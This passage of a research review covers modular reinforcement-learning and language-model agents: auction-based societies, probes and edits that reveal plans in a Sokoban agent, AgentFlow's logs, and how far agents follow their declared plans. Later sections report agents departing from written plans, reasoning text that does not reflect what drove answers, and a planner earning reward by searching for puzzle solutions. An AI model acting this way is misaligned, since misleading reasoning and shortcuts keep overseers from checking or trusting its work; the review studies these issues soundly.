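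The clones prevent a kind of inflation. Without them, in the example with a rival bid of 0.5, the winner pays 0.5, but the previous step's winner receives payment based on the full bid of 0.72. The bidder could raise its bid to 5 without paying any more, which would make the previous action look far too valuable. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble, and they prevent it by giving every action two identical bidders. The clone also bids 0.72, so the winner pays 0.72 and the payments match. In one of their tests, where the agent had to move along a chain of states to a reward at the end, societies without clones failed to find the best policy.

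Honest bidding is provably a Nash equilibrium in the cloned Vickrey society, so no bidder can gain by changing only its own bid. This doesn't guarantee that learning will reach the equilibrium. The bidders in the experiments use PPO to learn how much to bid, but each one tries to increase only its own immediate profit.

### The transfer and forgetting tests

Chang and colleagues used a series of rooms with labelled doors to test whether modularity makes an agent more adaptable. Each room contains the key to one door. Opening that door leads to the next room, and any other choice leaves the agent where it is. The agent first learned to open doors A, B and C in order. The researchers then replaced the last key, so the correct sequence became A, B, D.

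The experiments compared the cloned Vickrey society with PPO and with a factorised version of PPO, which gives each action a separate network but still turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. All three learned the original task at a similar speed. After the task changed, PPO needed 13.9 times as many samples as the society, and factorised PPO needed 6.1 times as many.

This was the largest difference among nine transfer tasks, though the society was the fastest in all nine. In the three-door tasks, its advantage was larger when the changed decision came later in the sequence. When only the last door changed, factorised PPO first became worse at choosing the earlier doors, which it had already learned, and then had to relearn them. The advantage is smaller when measured in computing time, because the society took about six hours to process 10 million samples and the other two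 methods took about three.

The result for factorised PPO suggests that separate networks aren't enough. The society also avoids shared probabilities, learns from single steps and uses an auction, and the result doesn't show which of these differences matters. A useful comparison would have been Q-learning with a separate network for each action, because if it transferred as well as the society, the auction would be unnecessary. Chang and colleagues note that such an algorithm would be easy to make and would also be modular, but they tested only methods that learn from the current policy's own experience.

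The experiment also doesn't fit the theory exactly. When the agent tries the old door C in the last room, it stays there, so the sequence of states contains a cycle. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply to the mistake the agent has to correct. The researchers mention that sequences with mistakes can contain cycles, but treat cycles as special cases in the theory.

Chang and colleagues also tested forgetting by training the agent on a task that required actions A and C, then on one that required B and D, and then on the first task again. The society relearned the first task more than ten times faster than PPO. This time factorised PPO did just as well as the society, so separate networks alone seem to have prevented most of the forgetting. The researchers conclude that the field still needs a theory of when independent learning signals matter more than separate networks.

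All of these tasks are tiny. The longest correct sequence has three actions, ten binary digits describe each state in the three-door task, and each network has two hidden layers of 20 units. The results are a useful check on the theory, but they provide little evidence about whether the same advantage would appear in an Atari game or a robot.

In a somewhat larger test in the 2020 paper, the society chose among three trained skills: opening a red door, going to a green goal and going to a blue goal. When the reward moved from the green goal to the blue one, the society adapted faster than an undivided policy that chose among the same skills. More of the undivided policy's weights changed, and they changed by larger amounts. Chang and colleagues describe this evidence as suggestive.

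### When descriptions go out of date

None of these experiments measured transparency, but they suggest a problem for it. Suppose an engineer works out what each part of an agent does and then retrains one part. If the training also changes the others, the earlier descriptions of them may no longer hold, and the engineer has to check everything again.

In Mujoban, training a new controller for the ant did not change the planner's weights, so a description of which instruction the planner gives for each map would still be correct. The completion predictor is less independent, because it shares layers with the perception module. Retraining perception for a maze with different walls might make the controller misjudge when it has finished an instruction.

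There is some evidence that such side effects are common in larger networks. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical DQN run on Atari, one update changes the preferred action in about 10% of states, a larger share than Clark and colleagues found for BTR. The same paper finds that these changes contribute significantly to exploration, but they also mean that a list of an agent's preferred actions can be partly wrong after a single update.

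Giving each action its own network would not prevent all of this, because interference can also occur between states, which the modularity criterion for actions does not cover. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how training on one batch of states changes a network's outputs for states outside the batch. In the cloned Vickrey society, the bidder for door A bids in every room, so an update in one room can still change its bid in another.

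A simpler way to keep descriptions valid is to stop training some of the parts. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) does this in an auction among language models, where the models' weights stay fixed and only small bidding networks learn. It also replaces the clones with competing agents that have different costs and abilities, because a winner with a clone pays its full valuation and makes no profit, so its owner has no reason to take part. In a question-answering task, this market succeeded 73.4% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a single agent using the same model, but the market cost about three times as much.

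*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) also keeps bids fixed. Its system improves by removing agents that run out of money and adding new ones with different written instructions, so each agent's instructions never change. Neither paper tested whether people understood the system better as a result.

A description of a module can become wrong even if the module's weights stay fixed. Mujoban's planner learned to estimate each instruction's value using the ball, and those estimates would probably be too high for the ant, which fails more often. Bids have a similar weakness, because each one depends on what the next winner will pay. If door C stops leading to a reward, an honest bid for door B has to fall, even though B is still the right door.

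## Plans and modules found inside undivided networks

Mujoban's modules exchange readable signals, but designers build no such signals into an undivided agent. Researchers have still found readable plans inside one undivided agent, a Sokoban player that was not designed to plan. Others have changed training so that a network forms modules by itself, or have worked out under what conditions a finished world model splits into simpler parts.

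### A Sokoban player without a planner

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a type of agent called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It plays ordinary Sokoban on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The agent is a single recurrent network, which carries memory from move to move, and it learned from reward alone. Unlike MuZero, it has no separate world model or search procedure. After training, it solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

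The memory has the same layout as the puzzle. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them using the current observation and the numbers stored for that square and its neighbours. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that plans in Sokoban would keep track of two things for every square:

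- **Approach direction:** the direction from which the player will next step onto the square.
- **Push direction:** the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square.

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill it in only after the agent had finished the level.

They then trained probes to predict these values from the network's memory. The smallest probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square, computes a weighted sum of them for each of the five answers using learned weights, and outputs the answer with the highest sum. With only 160 weights, it has little capacity to solve the puzzle by itself. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the observation, which shows what each square currently contains.

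They measured accuracy with the macro F1 score. For each answer, F1 combines how often the probe is right when it gives that answer with the share of squares with that correct answer that it finds. The macro score averages F1 over the five answers. Because "never" is correct for most squares, a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time, but its macro score would be only about 0.2. The table gives the scores for the second layer.

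| What the probe predicts | Squares it reads | From the network's memory | From the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push direction | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Push direction | 9 (3 by 3) | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Approach direction | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Approach direction | 9 (3 by 3) | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Letting the probes read neighbouring squares improved the control probes a lot but barely improved the others. The network therefore seems to store its predictions about a square at the corresponding position in its memory.

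The researchers also tested whether the agent instead stores a list of its next moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained larger probes, which read a layer's entire memory, to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes trained on the observation, so the agent doesn't seem to store its plan as a list, at least not in a form that such simple probes can read.

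### How the plan forms

The probe's answers can be drawn as arrows on the puzzle. The arrows usually join into routes from boxes to targets, and within the first few moves they often form a complete solution together. Plans for the boxes contain fewer mistakes than plans for the player's path.

The arrows change from tick to tick. Routes grow forwards from a box in some levels and backwards from a target in others, and several may grow at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which searches from the start and the goal at the same time until the two searches meet. In one level, the arrows first lead a box down a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing it there would block the player's way to another box, and within a few ticks the arrows switch to a longer route that leaves the corridor open. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent found a way round it, but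 when they removed a wall and opened a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the old route.

These are selected examples, mostly from levels that Bush and colleagues built to make plans easy to see. For broader evidence, they made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. During those ticks, the arrows became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did.

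Extra time also changed which levels the agent could solve. In one set of levels, the player starts next to a box that stands in front of a target in the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target earns an immediate reward but seals off another box at the far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three waiting steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if a plan has to grow back from the end of the corridor before it can affect the first move.

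Researchers already knew that DRC agents play better with extra time, but behaviour alone is weak evidence of planning. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examined transformers that had learned to solve new navigation tasks from experience within a single session. Earlier studies of how comparable agents behave had suggested that they plan with a model, but the paper found no sign of path planning or standard value learning inside these transformers. The earlier agents were different and may have planned, but an agent can do well at such tasks without planning.

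### From reading a plan to changing it

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it to choose actions. DRC has two outputs, the next move and an estimate of future reward. Information about where the boxes will go could affect the reward estimate but not the move. The control probes don't rule this out, because they only show that the information is hard to read directly from the observation.

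To find out whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues edited it. A trained probe has 32 weights for each answer, which form a direction in the network's memory. Adding these weights to the 32 numbers stored for a square should make the network treat that answer as correct:

new memory of the square = old memory + the probe's weights for the chosen answer

They tested this in levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the weights for "never" on every square of the short route, and the weights for the direction that leads along the long route at its start. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The routes were paths for the player in 200 levels and paths for a box in another 200. For comparison, they made the same edits with random weights of about the same overall size.

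| Layer edited | Player's path: probe weights | Player's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits with probe weights succeeded much more often than those with random weights, and the arrows decoded afterwards showed the new route. For the player's path, the random edits are a less reliable control than their averages suggest, because success rates varied between the five sets of random weights with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points. Some random disturbances on the short route apparently sent the player the other way. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where random weights almost never worked.

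Edits could also improve the agent's play. In 200 levels of the sealed-corridor type, it solved none without waiting. Adding the weights for "the player will step into the corridor" let it solve some of them, as if it had been given more time to think. The effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, marking the player's step worked very well, but marking only the direction of the box's push did no better than random weights. Bush and colleagues take this as a hint that the agent detects conflicts between its own path and a box's route around the second layer.

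The arrows are therefore readable and largely faithful. They are also more informative than h-DQN's current goal, because they show the whole intended route. But they don't show why the agent prefers one route to another.

### The mechanism behind the arrows

Later work on the same architecture addresses that question. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the individual channels of a separately trained DRC network, in which similar probes had already found plans (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for every square, so the three layers have 96 channels in all.

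Many channels were readable without a probe. In one, a high value on a square means that a box there will move right. Taufeeque and colleagues classed 59 channels as carrying parts of the plan. When they erased the values these channels kept from the previous move, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%.

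They also compared editing these channels with editing along a probe's direction, by measuring how often each made the agent take a different move. For boxes, editing the channels succeeded 86.3% of the time and editing along the probe's direction 82.5%. For the player's own movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, and conclude that probes find a representation that predicts behaviour but doesn't cause it. That seems too strong for the boxes, where the probe did nearly as well as the channels. But the results are a good reason not to assume that everything a probe reads contributes to the agent's decision.

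Knowing the channels made it possible to find the weights that build the plan. Suppose a box is in column 2 of a row and a target is in column 6. The box has to move right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. In a simplified version of the process:

1. The network recognises the box and the target, and marks "right" on columns 2 and 5.
2. One group of weights copies a mark to the next square in its direction, which adds column 3. Another copies it to the square before, which adds column 4.
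3. The two halves meet, and the route is complete.

The weights that let a route turn a corner are weaker than those that continue it straight, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them. At a wall, the network produces negative numbers, and the same copying weights spread these back along the route and erase it. If two routes for a box compete, the more strongly marked one suppresses the other. To test whether the negative numbers erase routes at dead ends, Taufeeque and colleagues made them positive when a route was about to fade. This kept the route in place 85.1% of the time in the channels for distant moves, and 48.9% of the time in the channels for the next few moves, where negative numbers also have other functions.

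This mechanism tends to select the route that connects first, a preference that the arrows alone would not reveal. The agent usually takes the shorter route because short routes normally connect sooner. When Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes, 13 and 7 squares long and each two squares from completion, the agent chose the longer one. Its training reward included a small penalty for every step, but the strength of a route doesn't measure its length. The researchers therefore describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. That goal may differ from the goal of its training, though in this case the difference is harmless.

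The explanation also helped repair a failure on grids larger than those in training, where the marks fade before the two halves of a route can meet. When the weights that maintain and extend routes were multiplied by 1.2, the network could solve a zigzag maze of 25 by 25 squares, whereas the original failed above 15 by 15. With a larger multiplier, the network could become stuck on a wrong route.

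The account is incomplete. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels or explain when the agent switches from one box to another. Moving the player one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. But they found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run.

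### Encouraging modules to form

DRC's channels are scattered over three layers, and finding them took a lot of manual work. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, tried to make the structure easier to find by changing the training process. They give every neuron a position on a flat map and penalise long connections:

penalty = λ Σ log( (d − d₀) |w| + 1 )

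The sum covers all connections in the network. Each connection has strength w and distance d between its two neurons. The constant d₀ adjusts how much length matters compared with strength, and λ sets the importance of the penalty relative to the reward. Suppose d − d₀ is 1 for a short connection and 3 for a long one. With a strength of 0.5, the short connection adds 0.41 to the sum and the long one adds 0.92. Because of the logarithm, a few strong connections also add less than many weak ones of the same total strength. At the shorter distance, two connections of strength 1 add 1.39 together, while one of strength 2 adds 1.10.

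A penalty like this could remove an important connection just because its neurons started far apart. To prevent this, the researchers regularly swapped the most strongly connected neurons in each layer with others in that layer if this lowered the penalty. After 4 million steps, they deleted the weakest connections and trained the network for another 2 million steps without the penalty.

The experiments used three small grid tasks. In one, the agent must go to the correct one of two keys. In another, it must reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third is a 3D version of the obstacle task. The agent receives the positions of objects relative to itself. As λ increased, the networks separated into one module for each axis of movement. For example, one module used horizontal positions to choose between left and right, and another used vertical positions to choose between up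 and down. In the key task, both modules still used the input that identifies the correct key, because neither could choose the right direction without it.

People can see such modules in a drawing of a small network, but larger networks need an automatic method. Soligo and colleagues started from the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups of nodes with more connections among themselves than chance would produce. It works poorly on neural networks, partly because each input connects to many neurons, and it tends to cut a module into pieces. Their version groups the inner neurons first and assigns the inputs afterwards. It then merges neighbouring groups as long as this increases the sum of two scores:

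- **Isolation:** the share of a module's total connection strength that stays inside the module. If the internal connections add up to 9 and those to other modules to 1, isolation is 0.9.
- **Correlation alignment:** how closely the groups match those found by looking at which neurons are active together.

The merging step raised average isolation by 16.8% and correlation alignment by 33.7%. Both scores measure structure and activity, so a high score doesn't show what a module does. To find out, the researchers change a module's weights before the agent starts to act and observe how the agent's behaviour changes. If a module controls horizontal movement, changing its weights should affect left and right moves but not up and down moves.

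Soligo and colleagues report that average reward, which in these tasks equals the success rate, fell moderately as they increased the penalty that produced the modules. The networks also responded more to the goal and less to the obstacles. Separating the axes may be part of the reason. An obstacle to the right blocks the agent only if it is also in the same row, so a module that receives only horizontal positions lacks the information to determine whether moving right is safe. If so, the agent becomes easier to understand partly because it has stopped combining the two axes, which it needs to do to avoid obstacles. A designer who divided the agent by axis would create the same problem, but would at least know about the choice.

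The researchers present modules as a way to interpret networks that are too large to study neuron by neuron, but their networks had just two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the grids were 4 by 4 squares, or 3 by 3 by 2 in the 3D task. The modules were easy to name because they matched an obvious division of the task. In a larger network, the penalty might produce well-separated modules that nobody can name.

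### Splitting a world model into parts

A world model can have the same problem. Director's world model represents the environment as a single list of 1,024 numbers, even if the maze, the robot's legs and the reward object behave more or less independently. In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) propose a mathematical framework for dividing such a model into simpler ones that each cover part of the world.

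They describe a world model as a transducer, which is a machine with a memory. At each step it receives an input x, such as an action, and has a memory state r. It then produces an output y and a new memory state r′ with probability

T = Pr( y, r′ | x, r )

Their first theorem is that a transducer can reproduce a relation between inputs and outputs if and only if no output depends on later inputs. The framework is therefore very general, since a model of the real world should never need information from the future.

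They also prove how to combine two transducers when one may use the other's outputs. The combined machine has a memory state for every pair of their memory states, and its probabilities are the products of theirs. In their example, an agent moves around a grid, with one transducer tracking its horizontal position and another its vertical position. On a 10-by-10 grid, a single model needs 100 memory states and, for each action, a table of 100 × 100 = 10,000 transition probabilities. Two separate models with 10 states each need only 10 × 10 = 100 probabilities apiece for each action, or 200 in total.

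Decomposition reverses this process, and the difficulty is finding the parts and the direction of influence between them. Boyd and colleagues use the rule that a transducer's output can't depend on future inputs as a test. Suppose a lamp lights up one step after someone presses a switch. A transducer can take the switch as its input and produce the lamp's behaviour. It can't take the lamp as its input and produce the switch's behaviour, because its output would depend on whether the lamp lights up one step later. They define two measures of how far an arrangement breaks this rule, one for cases where the model's internal variables are available and another that uses only observable signals. They can recover a network of simpler transducers by looking for the arrangement that breaks the rule least.

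The framework covers only feedforward networks, which have no loops. This is a serious limitation for reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect what it observes, and its observations affect what it does next. Two parts of a world can also influence each other, as when a rabbit and a wolf react to each other's moves. Boyd and colleagues leave such loops for future work.

Nobody has yet tested how well the method works on the world model of an agent like Director, either. Learned models contain errors, so their parts may be only approximately independent, and a researcher would have to decide how much influence between them to ignore. Even a perfect split might produce parts that people have no words for. The researcher would still have to work out, perhaps with probes, that one part stands for the legs.

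### The effort of finding structure

Reading Mujoban's map takes no research, because Karkus and colleagues fixed its meaning before training. Bush and colleagues had to guess what the network might represent, record thousands of episodes, train probes, and design levels in which an edit would have a visible effect to obtain DRC's arrows. Sokoban made the guessing easier, since the network's memory has the same layout as the puzzle. Bush and colleagues also report some evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

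The results also have to be checked again for each network, because the channel for "box moves right" may be in a different place in a newly trained DRC. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a program that labels channels by how well they predict later moves. On the network they had labelled by hand, the program correctly identified all four channels that pass the next move to the output, but its F1 score for the channels about boxes and the player was only 73.7%.

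However, the search can uncover things that no designed interface would show. Mujoban's interface shows only a direction, such as "north", so a researcher who wanted to know which box the planner was going for would need the same probes and edits. The undivided DRC network also kept its full performance, because nobody restricted what it could learn in order to make it readable.

AI systems may reduce the effort this research takes. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of six AI agents a trained DRC network, the Sokoban environment and the original research question, but no internet access. Chung had also worked on the original study. Du and Chung divided that study's results into 11 findings, and the agents recovered 75.8% of them on average over three runs. The published paper may have been in the training data of the agents' language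 models. But other research systems using the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the agents' success.

The question, whether the network forms internal plans, was already a considerable hint. The AI agents were best at finding suitable probes. They were weaker at using them for interventions, and they missed the finding that plans grow from both ends. One of the original researchers rated 24 of the agents' proposals for work beyond the original study, and gave three quarters of them a 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details.

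## Language-model agents with separate planners, tool users and checkers

Agents built from language models write their plans in ordinary words, whereas Bush and colleagues had to train probes to read the Sokoban player's plan. Many of these agents also have separate modules, where one model decides what to do next, another operates a tool such as a search engine, and a third checks the result. The modules pass text to each other, so a person can read the whole exchange afterwards. It is less clear how much of that text reflects what drives the agent's behaviour.

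### Four modules and a memory

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, describes the common agent design as a language model that chooses actions, combined with a memory, tools and checkers. Xu recommends separating planning from execution. The executor can then work under tighter permissions, and a person can approve risky steps.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, built a question-answering agent of this kind, called AgentFlow. Its planner, executor, checker and answer writer all start as the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with different instructions. It works as follows:

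1. The planner reads the question, the list of tools and the memory. It writes a justification, any context the tool will need, a subgoal and the name of one tool. It can choose Google search, Wikipedia search, a reader for single web pages, a Python coder, or another copy of the language model.
2. The executor turns the subgoal into a command and runs the tool.
3. The checker decides whether the evidence so far is complete and accurate enough to answer the question.
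4. A simple program copies the subgoal, tool, command, result and checker's verdict into the memory.
5. The planner starts another turn unless the checker's verdict is to stop or the agent has used up its turns. The answer writer then produces the final answer from the memory.

Li and colleagues describe the memory as "ensuring transparency and controllability of multi-turn decisions". However, the program doesn't copy the planner's justification into it, so the memory contains what the planner chose but not its stated reason.

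### Training the planner while the system runs

Li and colleagues trained only the planner. For each training question, the whole system makes eight attempts, and a separate model, GPT-4o, gives each final answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Every planner decision in an attempt then receives the same score:

A = (reward − average reward of the eight attempts) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

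If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every decision in the correct attempts scores 1.73, and every decision in the others scores −0.58. Training makes the planner more likely to write text that scored above zero and less likely to write text that scored below zero. It also limits the size of each update and slightly penalises the planner for drifting from the original model.

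This method, Flow-GRPO, gives every turn the same score, so it does not have to work out which turn earned the reward. Li and colleagues prove that the shared score lets it reduce a problem with many turns to separate updates for single turns. But decisions that had no bearing on the outcome get credit or blame along with the rest, as in the total-reward methods that Chang and colleagues examined.

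Other systems train more of their modules. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) trains its executor while the planner stays frozen, then trains the planner while the executor stays frozen. In *SAGE* (2026), a single model writes questions, filters them, plans and solves. Training updates all four roles together, and because they share weights, an update meant for the solver may also change how the planner behaves.

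### AgentFlow against single models

The table gives accuracy in per cent. GAIA is a benchmark of general assistant tasks, and the other columns average several benchmarks.

| System, all with 7 billion parameters per model | Search | GAIA | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone | 15.5 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 50.0 |
| Best single model with tools | 39.0 | 19.1 | 37.0 | 59.4 |
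| AgentFlow before training | 47.2 | 17.2 | 31.7 | 56.5 |
| AgentFlow after training | 57.3 | 33.1 | 51.5 | 63.5 |

Before training, AgentFlow was clearly better than the best single model only on search, and it was worse on maths. Dividing the agent into modules was therefore not enough to beat that model in every category, but AgentFlow did so after training.

The comparison with single models has some weaknesses. The second row combines the best results of several models, most of which specialise in either search or code, while AgentFlow has five tools and was trained on both search and maths questions. Comparing AgentFlow with a single model trained on the same questions with the same five tools would better test whether the division helps, but Li and colleagues don't report that comparison. Some of the benchmarks are also small. One maths test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3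 points.

Their ablations compare ways to obtain a good planner. Across six benchmarks, the system averaged 38.5% with an untrained planner. Using GPT-4o as the planner raised the average by 5.8 points, and training the planner with Flow-GRPO raised it by 17.2. Training the planner to imitate GPT-4o's logs lowered it by 19.0. The researchers attribute this drop to rewarding the right words instead of the right outcome. No ablation removes the checker or the memory, so their contributions are unknown.

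As in Mujoban, parts can be replaced after training. Putting GPT-4o inside the tools raised accuracy by 13 points on one search benchmark but by only 1 point on GAIA. The logs also make some effects of training easy to see. On medical exam questions, the share of tool calls that went to Google fell from 66% to 11%, while Wikipedia's share rose from 0% to 60%.

### A question with one wrong digit

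One GAIA question asks for the Tropicos database's ID number for Helotiales, an order of fungi, and for the check digit that number would have if it were a ten-digit ISBN. The check digit is the remainder when the sum of the nine digits, each multiplied by its position, is divided by 11. The trained agent found the ID, 100370510, with a Google search. The sum is 91, so the correct check digit is 3.

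Suppose Google search had returned the ID with its last two digits swapped. A simplified log might look like this:

| Turn | Subgoal | Tool | Result | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the ID | Wikipedia search | Nothing found | Continue |
| 2 | Find the ID | Google search | 100370501 | Continue |
| 3 | Calculate the check digit | Python coder | 4 | Stop |

The sum is now 92 and the answer is 4. A person can see from the log that the arithmetic is right and that the ID came from a single search. If they look up Helotiales in Tropicos, they will quickly trace the error to the second turn. Without the log, they would have only the answer "4" and no steps to check.

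However, nothing in the log marks the second turn as suspicious. The checker approves the wrong ID because it reads the same memory as the planner and has no other source. In the real run, the agent repeated the calculation before stopping. Here, repeating it would produce 4 again, which would look like confirmation. The log also doesn't show why the planner relied on one search result instead of looking for a second.

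Some of the real logs have gaps that are harder to explain. One question asks how long a journey from a nearby galaxy at almost the speed of light would last for an astronaut on board. The Python coder multiplied where it should have divided and got about 324 million years. The checker approved this, but the answer writer then gave 81 years, the correct one of the four options. Li and colleagues point out the mistake in the formula but present the run as a success. The log doesn't show where 81 came from. The answer writer may have redone the calculation or picked the most plausible option. In training, an attempt like this would earn the full reward despite the wrong formula.

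A log can also show how an agent reached its answer, which a benchmark score doesn't. In the game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four given numbers. Training raised AgentFlow's accuracy on this game from 31% to 53%, and the result counts towards its maths average. But in one successful run, the trained planner found the solution by searching Google for the puzzle. In another puzzle, the untrained agent used a 15 that wasn't among the given numbers, and the checker didn't flag the error.

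### Do agents carry out the plans they write?

AgentFlow plans one turn at a time, and a program passes each subgoal to the executor. Many other agents write a whole plan at the start and then work step by step with the plan in view, but nothing forces them to follow it.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested how often language-model agents follow their own plans, using three models and four benchmarks. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the steps the program could match, in the planned order, with extra actions allowed in between. On three of the benchmarks, agents did so in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the task. On simulated household tasks, the rate was 37% to 50% for plans of four or five steps, 5% to 21% for six or seven, and close to zero for longer plans. Rates were mostly higher on the fourth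 benchmark, which uses websites.

These figures are rough, because the program agreed only modestly with two human annotators, who agreed with each other about as much. Still, it would be unwise to treat a long plan at the top of a log as a summary of what follows.

The researchers also built executors that enforce the plan. One raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate on the household tasks from 48% to 92%, though some of the improvement comes from extra attempts, because this executor tries several plans and keeps the best result. Another, which divides the task into subgoals and tries only once, still reached 84%. Enforcing a plan can therefore improve an agent's success rate as well as the accuracy of its log. A judge model's ratings of the plans correlated only weakly with success, with coefficients of at most 0.18.

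In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied plans supplied by a developer. They analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent using four language models. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch it and validate the patch. The compliance score is the cube root of the product of three fractions:

- **Coverage:** the share of planned phases that the agent performed.
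- **Order:** the share of planned phases that it performed in the right order.
- **Fidelity:** the number of planned phases divided by the number of all phases, planned or performed.

If an agent finds the code, patches it and then stops, it scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity. Its compliance is the cube root of 0.25, or 0.63.

The researchers then changed the plan. When they removed the instruction to reproduce the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced it anyway. When they moved the instruction after the patch, Devstral-small often still reproduced the bug first. In such cases the agent seems to follow habits from training, so a plan that matches those habits will look more influential than it is.

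All four models still solved fewer problems without the plan. The drop was large even for DeepSeek-R1, which complied with the plan least. A plan can therefore affect an agent's behaviour without describing it. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four models. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) checked language-model agents' plans against formal rules and found little evidence that prompting strategies or agent architectures make these systems competent planners. A module called "planner" may be only a language model whose instructions call it a planner.

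### Does written reasoning show what mattered?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) explains that researchers have tested whether this reasoning is faithful by inserting mistakes into it, cutting it short or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the written reasoning.

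Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step without editing the text. They used the idea of advantage from reinforcement learning:

advantage of a step = chance of the same final answer after the step − chance of it before the step

They estimated these chances by having the model continue from each point 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about possibly having made an error. The first had no effect, but the second led it to a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the chance that it would reach its eventual final answer from about 52% to 94%.

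Steps that changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points were rare, making up 1.8% of the steps written by the smallest model in one test set of maths problems. Language models asked to pick out these steps from the text did badly, and the best scored a ninth of the maximum that the noise in the estimates allowed. Training helped them find these steps in wrong answers, where they reached about half the maximum, but they reached only 10% to 20% of it in correct answers.

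Du and colleagues also gave a small reasoning model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a hint in favour of one answer. The share of responses containing at least one step that mattered to the answer fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. With the hint, the model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time, so the hint had usually determined the answer before the reasoning began.

These are small models, and larger ones may differ. Even a step that the answer depends on has an advantage of zero if the model would almost certainly have written it anyway. The results do show that a person can't reliably tell which steps mattered by reading them.

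This suggests trusting some entries in a modular agent's log more than others. A program records the commands and the tools' outputs, so these are good evidence of what the agent did. The planner's justifications and the checker's reasons are the kind of text that Du and colleagues tested, and may have little to do with the decision. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents can store unfaithful reasoning in memory, where it may affect later decisions.

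AgentFlow's executor receives the planner's subgoal but not its internal calculations, so the planner can influence the executor's command only through what it writes. But the executor also receives the original question and could base the command on that instead of the subgoal. Li and colleagues don't report whether changing only the subgoal changes the command, and they didn't ask people to diagnose faults from the logs.

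### Experts inside a language model

Many language models also contain a very different kind of module. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have many small networks, called experts, instead of one large one. A router scores the experts for each token (a word or piece of a word) and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs, usually as a weighted sum. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

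Developers usually design the routing in mixture-of-experts models for efficiency, not to make each expert a specialist in a subject such as law or chemistry. If most tokens went to the same few experts, the rest would be wasted, so training often includes a penalty for uneven use. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) notes that this penalty makes experts partly redundant, and reports that the choice of experts for a token often depends little on the surrounding text. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) describes an extreme design in which a fixed mathematical function, rather than a learned one, assigns tokens to experts.

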